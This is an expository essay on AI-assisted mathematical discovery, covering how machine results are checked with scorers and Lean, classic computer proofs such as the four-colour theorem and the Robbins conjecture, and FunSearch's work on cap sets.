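# AI discoveries in mathematics and algorithms as evidence that scale can outrun human insight

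## The dispute over scale and insight, and how a machine discovery is checked

Since 2023, AI systems have produced new mathematical objects, algorithms and proofs. Most use language models, programs that learn from large bodies of text and can write prose, computer code and proofs. Such a system typically generates many candidate answers and keeps the few that pass a check. The results range from slightly better packings of shapes to proofs of famous open problems. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that dates from 1859. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. Two organisations that maintain proof-checking software certified it a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

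Researchers disagree about what this record implies. Some expect that many AI systems with roughly human research ability, working fast and in parallel, could solve problems that people cannot. A thousand copies of a system, each doing a year of one person's work in a week, would do 52,000 researcher-years of work in a year. Some plans for AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, rely on this expectation. Others hold that hard problems require an insight that makes them tractable, such as a reduction to something easier, a new object or a link between two fields. They think that adding workers who lack this insight mostly produces more failed attempts.

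Both intuitions appear in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a thread that Anh Nguyễn began on a forum for users of proof-checking software. The mathematician Timothy Chow wrote there that successful research combines persistence, ingenuity and the pooled knowledge of a whole community. He thought machines already had some ingenuity but still needed the ability to draw up large-scale plans of attack and to pose conjectures whose solutions would yield tools for other problems. His example was the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with a famously long proof that mathematicians could complete only by splitting it into pieces. Kevin Buzzard, another mathematician, thought it unlikely that most interesting problems have very short solutions. James Hanson replied that nobody can rule out a three-page elementary proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He also cited the board game Go, where,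 as he understood it, strong programs revealed openings that people had missed for thousands of years. Much of the dispute is about whether many hard problems have solutions that are within reach of known methods and that people merely overlooked. If they do, sheer volume of search should find them.

The general case for scale predates these results. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods which exploit computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He wrote that researchers tend to design for the computing power they have, while its cost keeps falling, so hand-built knowledge helps for a while and then hinders progress. Deep search beat the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same pattern appeared in speech recognition, computer vision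 and, twenty years after chess, Go. In his view, search and learning are the two methods that scale without limit. But Sutton was writing about how to build AI and did not discuss mathematical research. In chess and Go, the rules determine who has won, and a program can play millions of games against itself without a person judging any of them. How far his lesson applies to mathematics depends a good deal on which mathematical results can be checked as easily.

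### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

Checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. Someone looking for two smaller whole numbers whose product is 8,051 could try dividing it by the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) and would succeed on the twenty-third attempt, with 83. Someone given the answer, 83 × 97, needs only one multiplication to confirm it. The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. For a 600-digit product of two 300-digit primes, the check takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications by the school method, which a laptop does in an instant. Trying divisors in order would take on the order of 10³⁰⁰ steps. Much faster methods exist, but no published one would finish in any practical time on today's computers.

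Many mathematical questions have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomial formulas to move every point of space. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how it stretches or folds space near a point. According to the conjecture, if that determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map must undo the first. A single map that has a constant nonzero determinant but sends two different points to the same place is enough to refute the conjecture, and anyone can check such a map with routine algebra. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that mathematicians searched for decades before a counterexample was found with the help of AI.

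Generate-and-verify search produces many candidates and keeps only those that pass a check. Suppose the task is to fit two equal circles, as large as possible, into a square with sides of length 1. A candidate is a pair of centres. The scorer, a program that gives each candidate a number without human judgement, computes the largest radius at which the circles neither overlap nor cross a side. That radius is the smaller of the shortest distance from a centre to a side and half the distance between the centres. Centres side by side at (0.25, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.5) score 0.25. Centres on a diagonal, at (0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.7), score about 0.283, and moving them slightly outwards to (0.29, 0.29) and (0.71, 0.71) raises the score to 0.29. The generator can make random changes, keep the improvements and gradually approach the best possible value, about 0.293. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global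 Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) also uses circles to introduce the method, and adds that nothing in the loop depends specifically on geometry.

An accepted candidate of this sort is a construction, an explicit object whose existence proves a bound. The last pair of centres proves that the best radius is at least 0.29. Proving that no other pair does better takes an argument, because no number of further candidates would prove it.

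Recent systems replace random changes with changes proposed by a language model. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) illustrates one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, with a problem about graphs, which are sets of points with some pairs joined by edges. The aim is to give 50 points as many edges as possible without creating a triangle or a cycle of length four. An ordinary local search adds or removes one edge at a time. AlphaEvolve instead edits programs that generate graphs, a method called evolutionary program search. The language model rewrites the better programs, a scorer runs the new versions, and the best of them go back to the model for the next round. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that this works because many of the best mathematical objects can be described by short programs, so a search among programs may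 avoid the many irregular graphs where an edge-by-edge search gets stuck.

An easy check is not enough by itself, because it may not show how close a wrong answer is. In the circle problem a near miss gets a nearly good score, but in factoring it scores no better than any other wrong answer. Neither 81 nor 50 divides 8,051, and the check doesn't show that 81 is close to 83, which does. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve excels when a problem has a score that rises smoothly as answers improve, and sometimes struggles otherwise. Much of science lacks even an easy check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, contrasts mathematical constructions, which either have the required property or lack it, with machine-written hypotheses in biology, which nobody can check easily.

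### Scorers, proof checkers and expert readers

A scorer measures only what its programmer specified. If the programmer of the circle example forgets to require that the circles stay inside the square, two centres at opposite corners score 0.707, more than double the true optimum, even though most of each circle lies outside the square. This is a false acceptance, meaning a wrong or worthless candidate that passes. Real cases are harder to spot. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which applied AlphaEvolve to a problem in algebraic geometry, warns that an apparently perfect score can come from weak tests or a defect in the scoring. A scorer also tests only finitely many cases. A pattern that holds for every test up to size 20 may fail at 21, so a person or another system has to prove that it always holds.

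For proofs, the corresponding tool is a proof checker, and the one mathematicians use most is Lean. Leonardo de Moura released it in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Lean is a programming language in which a person or a machine can write out definitions, statements and proofs in full detail. A proof written this way is called a formalisation. A small trusted program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. The check is the same whether a person or a machine wrote the steps, so a language model's bad guesses do no harm as long as the kernel works and the final proof passes. This matters when a proof is too long for people to check by reading. The Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge's proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line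 a second, day and night.

Lean can still mislead in several ways. An author can write "sorry" in place of an argument or add a false axiom, but a standard command exposes both by listing every axiom on which a proof depends. Faults in the software are rarer and more serious. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) records that Lean's developers repaired a bug in July 2026 that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem. Such faults can matter even when nobody has bad intentions. Participants in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), a discussion opened by Jason Rute, recalled a language model whose published proofs included some that had passed only because of a software bug. The usual defence is to run a proof through several kernels written by different people in different programming languages, since the same bug is unlikely to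 be in all of them.

Checking a proof with more kernels cannot reveal that it proves the wrong statement. Tao (2026) gives an example in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*. He needed a formal proof of an inequality, and an AI system, AlphaProof, very quickly produced a valid proof of the formal version. But that version contained the expression n^(3/2), and Lean read the division as whole-number division, in which 3 divided by 2 is 1, so n^(3/2) meant n. For n = 100, the theorem used 100 instead of the intended 1,000. Tao blamed his own review of the formal statement, which another AI tool had drafted.

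The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* cautions that anyone can write a complicated statement in Lean, call it TheRiemannHypothesis and prove it without proving anything about the actual Riemann hypothesis. A proof therefore also needs a statement check, in which someone confirms that the formal statement matches the intended problem. Rothgang (2024) recommends asking an experienced Lean user to read the statement, and also proving some interesting theorem about it, because a badly formed statement tends to cause trouble as soon as one works with it. The research group Epoch AI, which tests models on open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, used software to draft formal statements for 17 problems that lacked one, then had Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, review every draft. Once people have settled the statement, a tool called Comparator can confirm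 that a submitted proof proves exactly that statement. Even with this check, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists human error in the statement among the things one must take on trust.

Erdős stated some of his problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026). The forum thread that Nguyễn began was about problem 124, which the company Harmonic's system Aristotle had solved in Lean. Bloom commented there that Aristotle had proved the easier of Erdős's two versions, and that its solution appeared to have no bearing on the harder version in the original paper.

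Lean also does not measure whether a theorem is worth having. It will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, as the mathematician Alex Kontorovich remarked to the Simons Foundation. Mathematicians still rely on experts to judge a theorem's worth and to check proofs written in ordinary language. An expert can recognise a reworded old argument, notice that a result is already in the literature, and say whether a proof explains anything. Hou, Gukov and colleagues (2026) ran an AI system on 700 conjectures from Bloom's site. The system checked its own arguments in natural language to reduce the number of candidates, and human experts then judged the rest for correctness and novelty.

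But experts get tired and skim, and fluent machine-written text has few of the usual warning signs of error. The post *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* describes a mathematician who read a PDF written by a language model and missed an outright error in its account of a standard construction. An AI system then caught the error by proving the passage false. When a colleague later sent the mathematician twelve pages of machine-written mathematics, he refused to read them and asked for a version in Lean.

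### Three ways to exceed human insight

A discovery that passes its checks may exceed human insight in one sense but not in another. In the weakest sense, it only has to be a result that people had not reached. The solution to Problem 124 qualifies, but a problem can remain open because nobody has tried to solve it, not only because it is hard. Bloom doubted that anyone had seriously thought about Problem 124, and he compared its difficulty to that of competition problems.

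The claim that a machine had an idea that people had not had is stronger, and much harder to establish. In May 2026 an AI model refuted a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős had expected the number to grow barely faster than n, and the model's construction exceeds that by a fixed power of n. The Mathematical Association of America notes that the model worked with ideas and strategies that mathematicians had already explored, and lists its starting hypothesis, that Erdős was wrong, as one of its crucial contributions. But the construction also applies a theorem from number theory to geometry, and mathematicians ordinarily call a link between fields an insight. Whether the construction counts as a new idea depends on whether one judges the ingredients or their combination.

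People may also be unable to follow a result at all. This is little evidence of a new idea, because a proof can be unreadable just because it has too many cases, and a new idea may seem obvious once somebody has had it. Mathematicians differ on how much it matters whether people can understand a proof. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, takes as his motto a remark by the geometer William Thurston that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, and Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems and proofs the residue of the work. By that standard, a proof that nobody understands leaves most of the job undone. But a mathematician who only needs to know that a lemma is true in order to build on it can be content with a check by the proof assistant's kernel.

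Which of these descriptions fits a given discovery depends on the answers to five questions.

1. What did the system search? It may have gone through a fixed list of cases, or through a space of objects, programs or proofs too large for anyone to list.
2. What checked the candidates, and what could that check have missed?
3. What did people supply? In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), a project on Banach spaces (a kind of infinite-dimensional space), the proof search was fully model-driven, yet people chose the harder problems, picked out the outputs worth checking, verified the mathematics and corrected minor mistakes.
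4. What did it cost? The measure may be computing time, money or tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, and it should include the failed attempts.
5. Did a new idea appear, one that specialists did not already have and can use on other problems?

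## Exhaustive computer proofs before language models

Computers helped settle several well-known open problems long before language models existed. For the four-colour theorem, the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem and the projective plane of order 10, people reduced the question to a finite list of cases, and a computer then went through the whole list, a method called exhaustive search. The program that proved the Robbins conjecture instead explored an endless space of possible deductions and found a short proof.

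### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours seemed to be enough to colour any map so that countries with a common border differ. There are infinitely many maps, so no computer can try them all. The way around this goes back to a supposed proof that Alfred Kempe published in 1879. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries, so that four colours are enough for every smaller map. If this map had a country with three neighbours, we could shrink that country to a point and colour the smaller map with four colours. The three neighbours would use at most three of them, leaving one free for the country when it is restored. The map would then need only four colours, so a smallest five-colour map cannot contain a country with three neighbours.

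Kempe showed that every map he had to consider contains a country with at most five neighbours. His argument for countries with four neighbours was also sound, but in 1890 Percy Heawood found a flaw in Kempe's argument for countries with five.

Kempe's strategy was still usable despite the flaw. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries reducible if one can show that it never occurs in a smallest map that needs five colours, and they call a set of arrangements unavoidable if every relevant map contains at least one of them. An unavoidable set of reducible arrangements proves the theorem, because a smallest map that needs five colours would have to contain an arrangement that it cannot contain. Kempe's set had four members, one of which he had failed to prove reducible. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, completed a set of nearly 1,500 much larger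 arrangements.

They proved that the set was unavoidable with a technique called discharging, which Heinrich Heesch had introduced in a simpler form. Each country starts with a charge equal to 6 minus its number of neighbours, and the charges on any relevant map add up to 12. Charge then moves between neighbouring countries by a fixed rule. The total is still 12, so at least one country must end up with a positive charge, and listing the surroundings in which this can happen gives an unavoidable set.

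Appel and Haken illustrate this with a simple rule for maps in which every country has at least five neighbours. Each country with exactly five starts with a charge of 1 and gives a fifth of a unit to every neighbour that has seven or more. It keeps some charge only if it borders a country with five or six neighbours. A country with seven neighbours starts at −1 and becomes positive only if at least six of its neighbours have five neighbours each, in which case two of those six border each other. A country with eight starts at −2 and can receive at most 8/5, and larger ones fall even further short. So every such map has a country with five neighbours next to one with five or six. Neither of these pairs is reducible, so Appel and Haken needed a far more elaborate rule.

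The computer tested each arrangement for reducibility. Roughly, the program went through the possible colourings of the ring of countries around the arrangement and checked that each one either extended to the countries inside or could be changed into one that did by swapping two colours along a chain of countries. Each additional country in the ring multiplied the computing time by about four. Appel and Haken kept the rings to 14 countries or fewer and used 1,200 hours on three computers.

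Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem is an exhaustive check of a list of arrangements, but they found the list by trial and error, with a computer testing many of the trials. From 1972 they had a program try out discharging rules, and they revised it after studying each set of runs. By 1975, they write, it "began to surprise us" with compound strategies that were often cleverer than anything they would have tried. They thought it superior to them in some intellectual areas as well as in mechanical work. But when the procedure needed structural changes later that year, they discarded the program and did the discharging by hand. They analysed some 10,000 neighbourhoods and made about 500 changes to the procedure, using the reducibility programs to find where it failed.

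The journal's referees checked the discharging from the authors' notes and ran an independent program to check reducibility. *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1997) gave a new proof along the same lines, using 633 arrangements. In 2005 the computer scientist Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. His proof covered the human argument as well as the computation. Casselman (2008) observed in *About the Cover*, a note on Gonthier's work, that formalising a proof often makes the original much clearer to people too.

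The proof confirmed what most people already believed but gave no short reason for it. Thomas, in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem*, calls the result "not yet fully understood". The method has continued to produce new mathematics, though. Fifty years after the computer confirmed the theorem, *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026) gives another proof, in which a computer also checks how the discharging rules combine. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that this proof is in some ways even more complicated than earlier ones, but that it led to a far more efficient way of colouring maps. The time the new colouring method needs grows almost in proportion to the size of the map.

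### Pythagorean triples and the plane of order 10

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem asks whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for a solution. The best known colouring had reached 7,664, and nobody knew whether there was a limit. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The answer is therefore no, because any colouring of all the numbers would include a colouring of the first 7,825.

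Reducing the problem to a finite one took a single line of reasoning, but it left 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, a number with 2,356 digits. Heule and colleagues rewrote the problem as a formula with one true-or-false variable for each number. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make such a formula true, can also prove that no such values exist. The formula has two conditions for each triple, that its members are not all red and that they are not all blue. If a number belongs to only one triple, that triple can be dropped, because the number can be coloured last, in whichever colour satisfies both conditions. Repeating this step left 3,745 numbers. Swapping red and blue throughout a valid colouring gives another valid one, so the researchers also fixed the colour of 2,520, the number that occurs in the most triples.

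They then split the problem into a million cases, each of which fixed the colours of between 12 and 49 numbers, and split these into billions of smaller ones. Fixing a few colours forces others. If 3 and 4 are red, then 5 must be blue, and 12 and 13 cannot both be blue because 5, 12 and 13 also form a triple. Much of the human skill went into deciding which numbers to split on. By tuning the constants in the formula that made this choice, they reduced the estimated computing time from 300,000 processor hours to 35,000. The run took about two days on 800 processor cores.

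Anyone can check the colouring up to 7,824 in a second, but to show that none exists up to 7,825, the solver had to record a refutation of every case, which took almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which others can regenerate the record, and estimated that regenerating and checking the proof would take about 29,000 processor hours. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a further check of all million cases by a formally verified program. That check assumed that the formula correctly expressed the original problem, and researchers later formally proved this too.

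The solution explains a small part of why no valid colouring can include 7,825. In every valid colouring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have the same colour, while 625 and 7,800 have the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, which therefore cannot be either colour. But the reason those four numbers must be coloured that way is hard to find in the computation. Heule and colleagues write that, from a human point of view, such proofs are "a giant heap of random information". They ask whether a human-readable proof exists and leave open whether there is also a limit for three or more colours.

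The search for a projective plane of order 10 relied on a deeper reduction. Science News describes the problem as filling in a table with 111 rows and 111 columns. Every row and every column must have exactly 11 filled cells, and any two rows must have exactly one filled column in common. Treat each row as a string of 0s and 1s, and add rows together in all possible ways, counting 1 + 1 as 0. Let w₁₂ be the number of resulting strings that contain exactly twelve 1s, and so on. Bright (2026), in *Can We Trust the Machine?*, recounts how Edward Assmus and H. F. Mattson proved that any such plane would satisfy

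w₁₉ = 141w₁₂ − 27w₁₅ + 7w₁₆ + 24,675.

Computer searches in the 1970s and 1980s showed that all four counts would have to be zero. The equation would then become 0 = 24,675, so the plane cannot exist. The search for strings with nineteen 1s was by far the hardest. Clement Lam and his colleagues completed it using about two years of computing on a VAX 11/780 and three months on a Cray-1A supercomputer.

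Lam (1991), in *The Search for a Finite Projective Plane of Order 10*, wrote that the result ended the hope that a known set of necessary conditions for such designs was also sufficient. Yet he stressed that it was "only an experimental result". The Cray reportedly made about one memory error per thousand hours, so he expected two or three during the run. He argued that these were very unlikely to matter, because a plane would contain 24,675 strings with nineteen 1s, and the search could have found the plane from any of them.

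That argument covers random hardware faults but not mistakes in the program. *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem* (Bright, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the hardest part of the search with a SAT solver. Lam's search, a 2011 re-check and the SAT search each gave a different count of the intermediate cases. The SAT solver also found a 51-column partial plane that the re-check had supposedly ruled out. All three searches still led to the same conclusion, that no complete plane exists. The newer proof takes up 110 tebibytes, and readers still have to trust that its formulas describe the problem correctly.

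### The Robbins conjecture

Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1933 Edward Huntington showed that all its laws follow from three equations. Two of them state that the order and grouping of terms in a sum do not matter. Herbert Robbins then proposed a simpler replacement for the third:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

If + means "or" and n means "not", the left side is equivalent to "(x or y) and (x or not y)", which is true exactly when x is true. So every Boolean algebra obeys the equation. Robbins conjectured the converse, that anything that obeys his equation and the two rules about sums is a Boolean algebra. He and Huntington could not prove it, and the logician Alfred Tarski and his students later studied it.

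People supplied an important reduction here as well. In the early 1980s S. Winker proved that the conjecture would follow if every Robbins algebra contained two elements C and D with n(C + D) = n(C). He wrote the proof by hand, drawing on what he had seen in runs of automated theorem provers. *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) reports how McCune's program EQP proved that such a pair always exists. EQP started from the Robbins equation and the assumption that no such pair exists, and combined equations to derive new ones until two of them contradicted each other. Each new equation could be combined with earlier ones, so the search could have gone on forever without reaching a contradiction. EQP found one on 10 October 1996, after about eight days on a single processor.

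EQP could do so partly because it skipped most of the possibilities. *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture* (Hurd, 2004) gives an example in which two short expressions can be matched in 1,044,569 ways, of which EQP's rule kept 139. In principle, such a rule can make the program miss a proof. It would invalidate an exhaustive search, because a single skipped case might contain the colouring or the plane that the search is meant to rule out. The Robbins conjecture needed only one successful chain of deductions, and the validity of that chain did not depend on how EQP found it. In this respect, EQP is more like recent language-model systems than the exhaustive searches are.

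McCune used EQP's result to guide a second prover, Otter, which wrote out every step for a checking program simple enough for people to inspect. The proof was short enough to check by hand, and McCune later published simpler versions. Hurd calls the original proof the first checkable computer proof of a theorem that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. Although people could follow each step, every proof known in 2000 was still based on EQP's, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Robbins equation*.

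### Is a proof that nobody can read still a proof?

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that Appel and Haken's work was not a proof in the traditional sense. A mathematician can follow a traditional proof from beginning to end and see by reasoning alone that the conclusion is true, but nobody can do this with the reducibility calculations. Tymoczko held that the four-colour proof has a gap here, and that the results of a well-designed experiment fill it. Someone who accepts the theorem is then relying partly on evidence about how a machine behaved. His objection applies even more strongly to a 200-terabyte refutation, but hardly at all to the Robbins proof.

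Before Tymoczko wrote, Appel and Haken had already answered similar doubts from mathematicians by arguing that reading a proof does not guarantee its correctness either. When an argument is long and consists mostly of calculation, they wrote, it is hard to believe that checking by hand will catch every error, and checking the program is probably more efficient. Kempe's short, readable proof of the four colour theorem, for example, stood for eleven years before Heawood pointed out the flaw. Gonthier's formalisation later strengthened their case, because a sceptic now has to trust only the theorem's statement and a much smaller, more widely used checker instead of the 1976 programs. The sceptic must still rely to some extent on a physical machine, but people who check long calculations by hand also rely on their memory and attention.

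Secco and Pereira (2017) reply more directly to Tymoczko by questioning the comparison with an experiment. They apply the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments and conclude that it removes some of the alleged problems. On a common reading of that distinction, an experiment shows what happens to occur, while a proof establishes what must result if one follows a procedure correctly. A computer that drops a digit has failed to carry out the calculation, just like a person who adds up a column wrongly, and the mistake is no evidence about the sum itself. But one still needs some reason to believe that the machine followed the procedure, and the conflicting counts in the searches for a plane of order 10 show that this is a practical concern.

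These arguments defend the claim that the theorems are true, but they do not explain why four colours are enough, which many mathematicians also wanted from a proof. Appel and Haken thought this might be too much to ask, because some important theorems may have no proof short enough for a person to check. They did not know whether the four-colour theorem was one of them. The 1997 and 2026 proofs still need a computer.

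## FunSearch and the search for large cap sets

In December 2023 Google DeepMind announced FunSearch, an evolutionary program search and the predecessor of AlphaEvolve. As with the program that proved the Robbins conjecture, only one of its attempts has to succeed. Its best-known results concern cap sets, sets of points that avoid a certain pattern. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues describe them as the first discoveries made on established open problems with a large language model.

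### What a cap set is

A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line. Each point has n coordinates, and each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. Three different points lie on a line if their values in each coordinate add up to a multiple of 3, which happens exactly when the three values are all equal or all different.

In two dimensions, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. None of these points contains a 2, so no three of them can have three different values in a coordinate, and three different points cannot agree in every coordinate. Any fifth point completes a line. For example, (2,2) lies on a line with (0,0) and (1,1), and (0,2) lies on a line with (0,0) and (0,1). No cap set in two dimensions has more than 4 points.

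By the same argument, the 2ⁿ points without a 2 form a cap set in n dimensions. Larger cap sets exist in three or more dimensions. In three dimensions, the maximum is 9 points, one more than this method gives. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions, where a set called the Hill cap has 112 points. Eight dimensions contain 6,561 points, and Zhai, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *X-evolve*, put the number of ways to choose 512 of them at about 10⁷⁷⁹. Terence Tao once called the cap set problem "perhaps my favourite open question". It is related to a classical question about how many primes one can choose without including three evenly spaced ones, such as 3, 7 and 11.

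### How FunSearch works

People wrote most of the program that builds the cap sets. It gives every point a priority, then goes through the points from highest to lowest, adding each one unless it would complete a line with two points already chosen. The result is always a cap set, and its size depends only on the order in which the points are considered. The language model rewrites only the priority function, which takes a point and returns a number.

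The first priority function returned 0 for every point, which leaves the points in their original order. If that is dictionary order, the program in two dimensions takes (0,0) and (0,1), skips (0,2), takes (1,0) and (1,1), and skips the rest. In eight dimensions, the same order gives the 256 points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. To produce a larger set, a priority function has to move certain points up the list.

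To get a new function, FunSearch picks two of the better functions it has stored and puts them in a prompt, with the lower-scoring one first. It labels them version 0 and version 1 and adds the opening line of a version 2, which the language model completes. The researchers used Codey, a Google model for writing code, without training it further for the task. FunSearch then runs the human-written program with the new function, and the scorer confirms that the result is a cap set and returns its size. FunSearch discards functions that crash, produce an invalid result or take longer than 30 seconds, and stores the others for later prompts.

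If FunSearch always used its highest-scoring functions, it could soon fill up with near-copies of one mediocre idea. It therefore keeps ten separate populations of functions, called islands, and takes both functions in a prompt from the same island. Every four hours it empties the five islands whose best functions score lowest and restarts each with the best function from a randomly chosen surviving island.

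Within an island, FunSearch groups functions that have identical scores, then picks a group with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the group's score. When T is small, it picks the highest-scoring group nearly every time, and a larger T makes the other groups more likely to be picked. FunSearch lowers T steadily as the island adds 30,000 functions, then resets it to its starting value. Within the chosen group, it favours shorter functions.

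### A larger cap set and a faster growth rate

FunSearch matched the best known sizes in dimensions three to seven. In eight dimensions it found a cap set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. The result is easy to check because any two points lie on a line with exactly one other point. A program only has to confirm, for each of the 130,816 pairs, that this other point is not in the set. The old record combined smaller cap sets in a complicated way, but nobody had given FunSearch a rule for combining them.

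Mathematicians are more interested in how fast the maximum grows with the dimension. If cₙ is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions, the nth root of cₙ approaches a constant C between 2 and 3. Any cap set gives a lower bound on C, because joining the coordinates of each point in one cap set to those of each point in another produces a cap set in the combined dimension. Copies of the 512-point set give 512² points in 16 dimensions, 512³ in 24, and so on, so C is at least the eighth root of 512, or about 2.181. This is weaker than the bound the Hill cap already gave, 112^(1/6) or about 2.195, and the record before FunSearch was 2.2180. A cap set in eight dimensions would need at least 586 points to beat that record in this way.

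The better bounds come from admissible sets, which give more efficient ways to combine small cap sets. As *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) recounts, Yves Edel used one in 2004 to reach 2.2173, and Fred Tyrrell later reached 2.2180 by finding a better one with a SAT solver. An admissible set of the kind used here consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s. All the strings have the same number of nonzero entries, but no two have them in the same positions. Any three strings must also have a position where their values are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2, in some order. To build a large cap set, one replaces each entry with the coordinates of a point from a smaller set, and the entry determines which set is used. The condition on three strings ensures that, in at least one block of coordinates, the three points cannot add up to zero.

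FunSearch's best admissible set has 237,984 strings, each with 24 entries, of which 17 are nonzero. In the construction that gives the record, every entry becomes a block of 24 coordinates. There are 112⁴ ways to fill a block for a nonzero entry and 48 × 112³ for a zero. The result is a cap set in 576 dimensions with

237,984 × (112⁴)¹⁷ × (48 × 112³)⁷

points. That is about 632 times as many as one gets by simply combining 96 copies of the Hill cap. Its 576th root is 2.2202, the new lower bound.

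The best upper bound is about 2.755, which Dion Gijswijt and Jordan Ellenberg, later a co-author of the FunSearch paper, proved in 2017. FunSearch closed about 0.4% of the gap between the two bounds. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call this the largest improvement in 20 years and acknowledge that the upper bound is still far away. Edel's 2004 improvement on Robert Calderbank and Peter Fishburn's 1994 lower bound of 2.2101 was more than three times as large.

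### Which parts of the system mattered

Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512 points, according to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. Admissible sets were much easier, and all 15 runs on them beat the old bound on C. One of the harder targets was a complete set of strings with 15 entries, 10 of them nonzero, which means a set with one string for each of the 3,003 possible choices of nonzero positions. Finding it took about two million programs, and the researchers estimated that repeating such an experiment would take two days and cost $800 to $1,400.

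They used the same target to test FunSearch with parts removed. The full system found the complete set in two of five runs. A version that put only one earlier function in each prompt succeeded once. A version with a single population came close but never succeeded. Results were far worse when the researchers used only the initial prompt instead of building new ones from the best functions, or asked the model to write code for the whole ordering instead of just a priority function.

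The choice of language model mattered less than having one at all. With StarCoder, a smaller open model, none of the five runs found the complete set, but they found sets large enough to beat the old bound on C. The researchers also replaced the language model with random edits, such as inserting an operation or changing a variable. They tuned these edits by hand so that the edits could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs. After more than 50 million programs, every run was still at least 240 strings short. The researchers had expected worse, and they took the result as a sign of how much the human-written program and the selection procedure contribute.

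In his review *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) reports that the best run with Codey started 1,161 strings short of the complete set. It was 468 short after 840 calls to the model and 75 short after 88,548, and it finished at call 1,732,100. Progress was rapid early on, but about 95% of the calls went into finding the last 75 strings.

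Romera-Paredes and colleagues also compared FunSearch with a SAT solver, running 1,024 copies of the solver in parallel for at least 50 hours on each problem. On its own, the solver found a complete set only for strings with 9 entries, while FunSearch managed 12. When the researchers added restrictions that Tyrrell had worked out by hand, the solver reached 11. FunSearch reached 15 after they restricted it to symmetric sets, but they did not report giving the solver the same restriction. This last comparison therefore doesn't show how much of FunSearch's lead came from its search method and how much came from the symmetry.

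### What the researchers learned from the programs

Since FunSearch produces programs, the researchers could study how it had built its record sets. They first looked at the 512 points in the order the program had added them. The first 128 points had no zeros, the next 256 had exactly four nonzero coordinates, and the last 128 had five. This pattern would have been harder to notice in an unordered list.

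The researchers also used the winning priority function to understand the cap set's structure. With the coordinates numbered from 0 to 7, the function checks whether coordinates 1 and 7 match, then 2 and 6, and in some cases 3 and 5. The researchers called each match a reflection. They found that the cap set's 128 points without zeros are exactly the zero-free points with at least two reflections. Similar rules describe the rest, so the researchers could write the whole cap set as four groups of 128 points. To them, this looked strikingly similar to the construction of the Hill cap.

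The programs for admissible sets led to a more useful discovery, a symmetry in the sets themselves. FunSearch had found a complete set of strings, each with 12 entries, 7 of them nonzero, which raised the bound on C to 2.2184. To get a more readable program, the researchers restarted the search from the one that built this set and added a small penalty for each high-priority string that did not end up in the set. The new program treated the 12 positions as four groups of three, and rotating the entries within a group, for instance from 0, 1, 2 to 2, 0, 1, did not change a string's priority. The researchers then confirmed that the admissible set has the same symmetry. Less than 1% of complete sets of this type have it, yet all three runs that found a complete set found a symmetric one.

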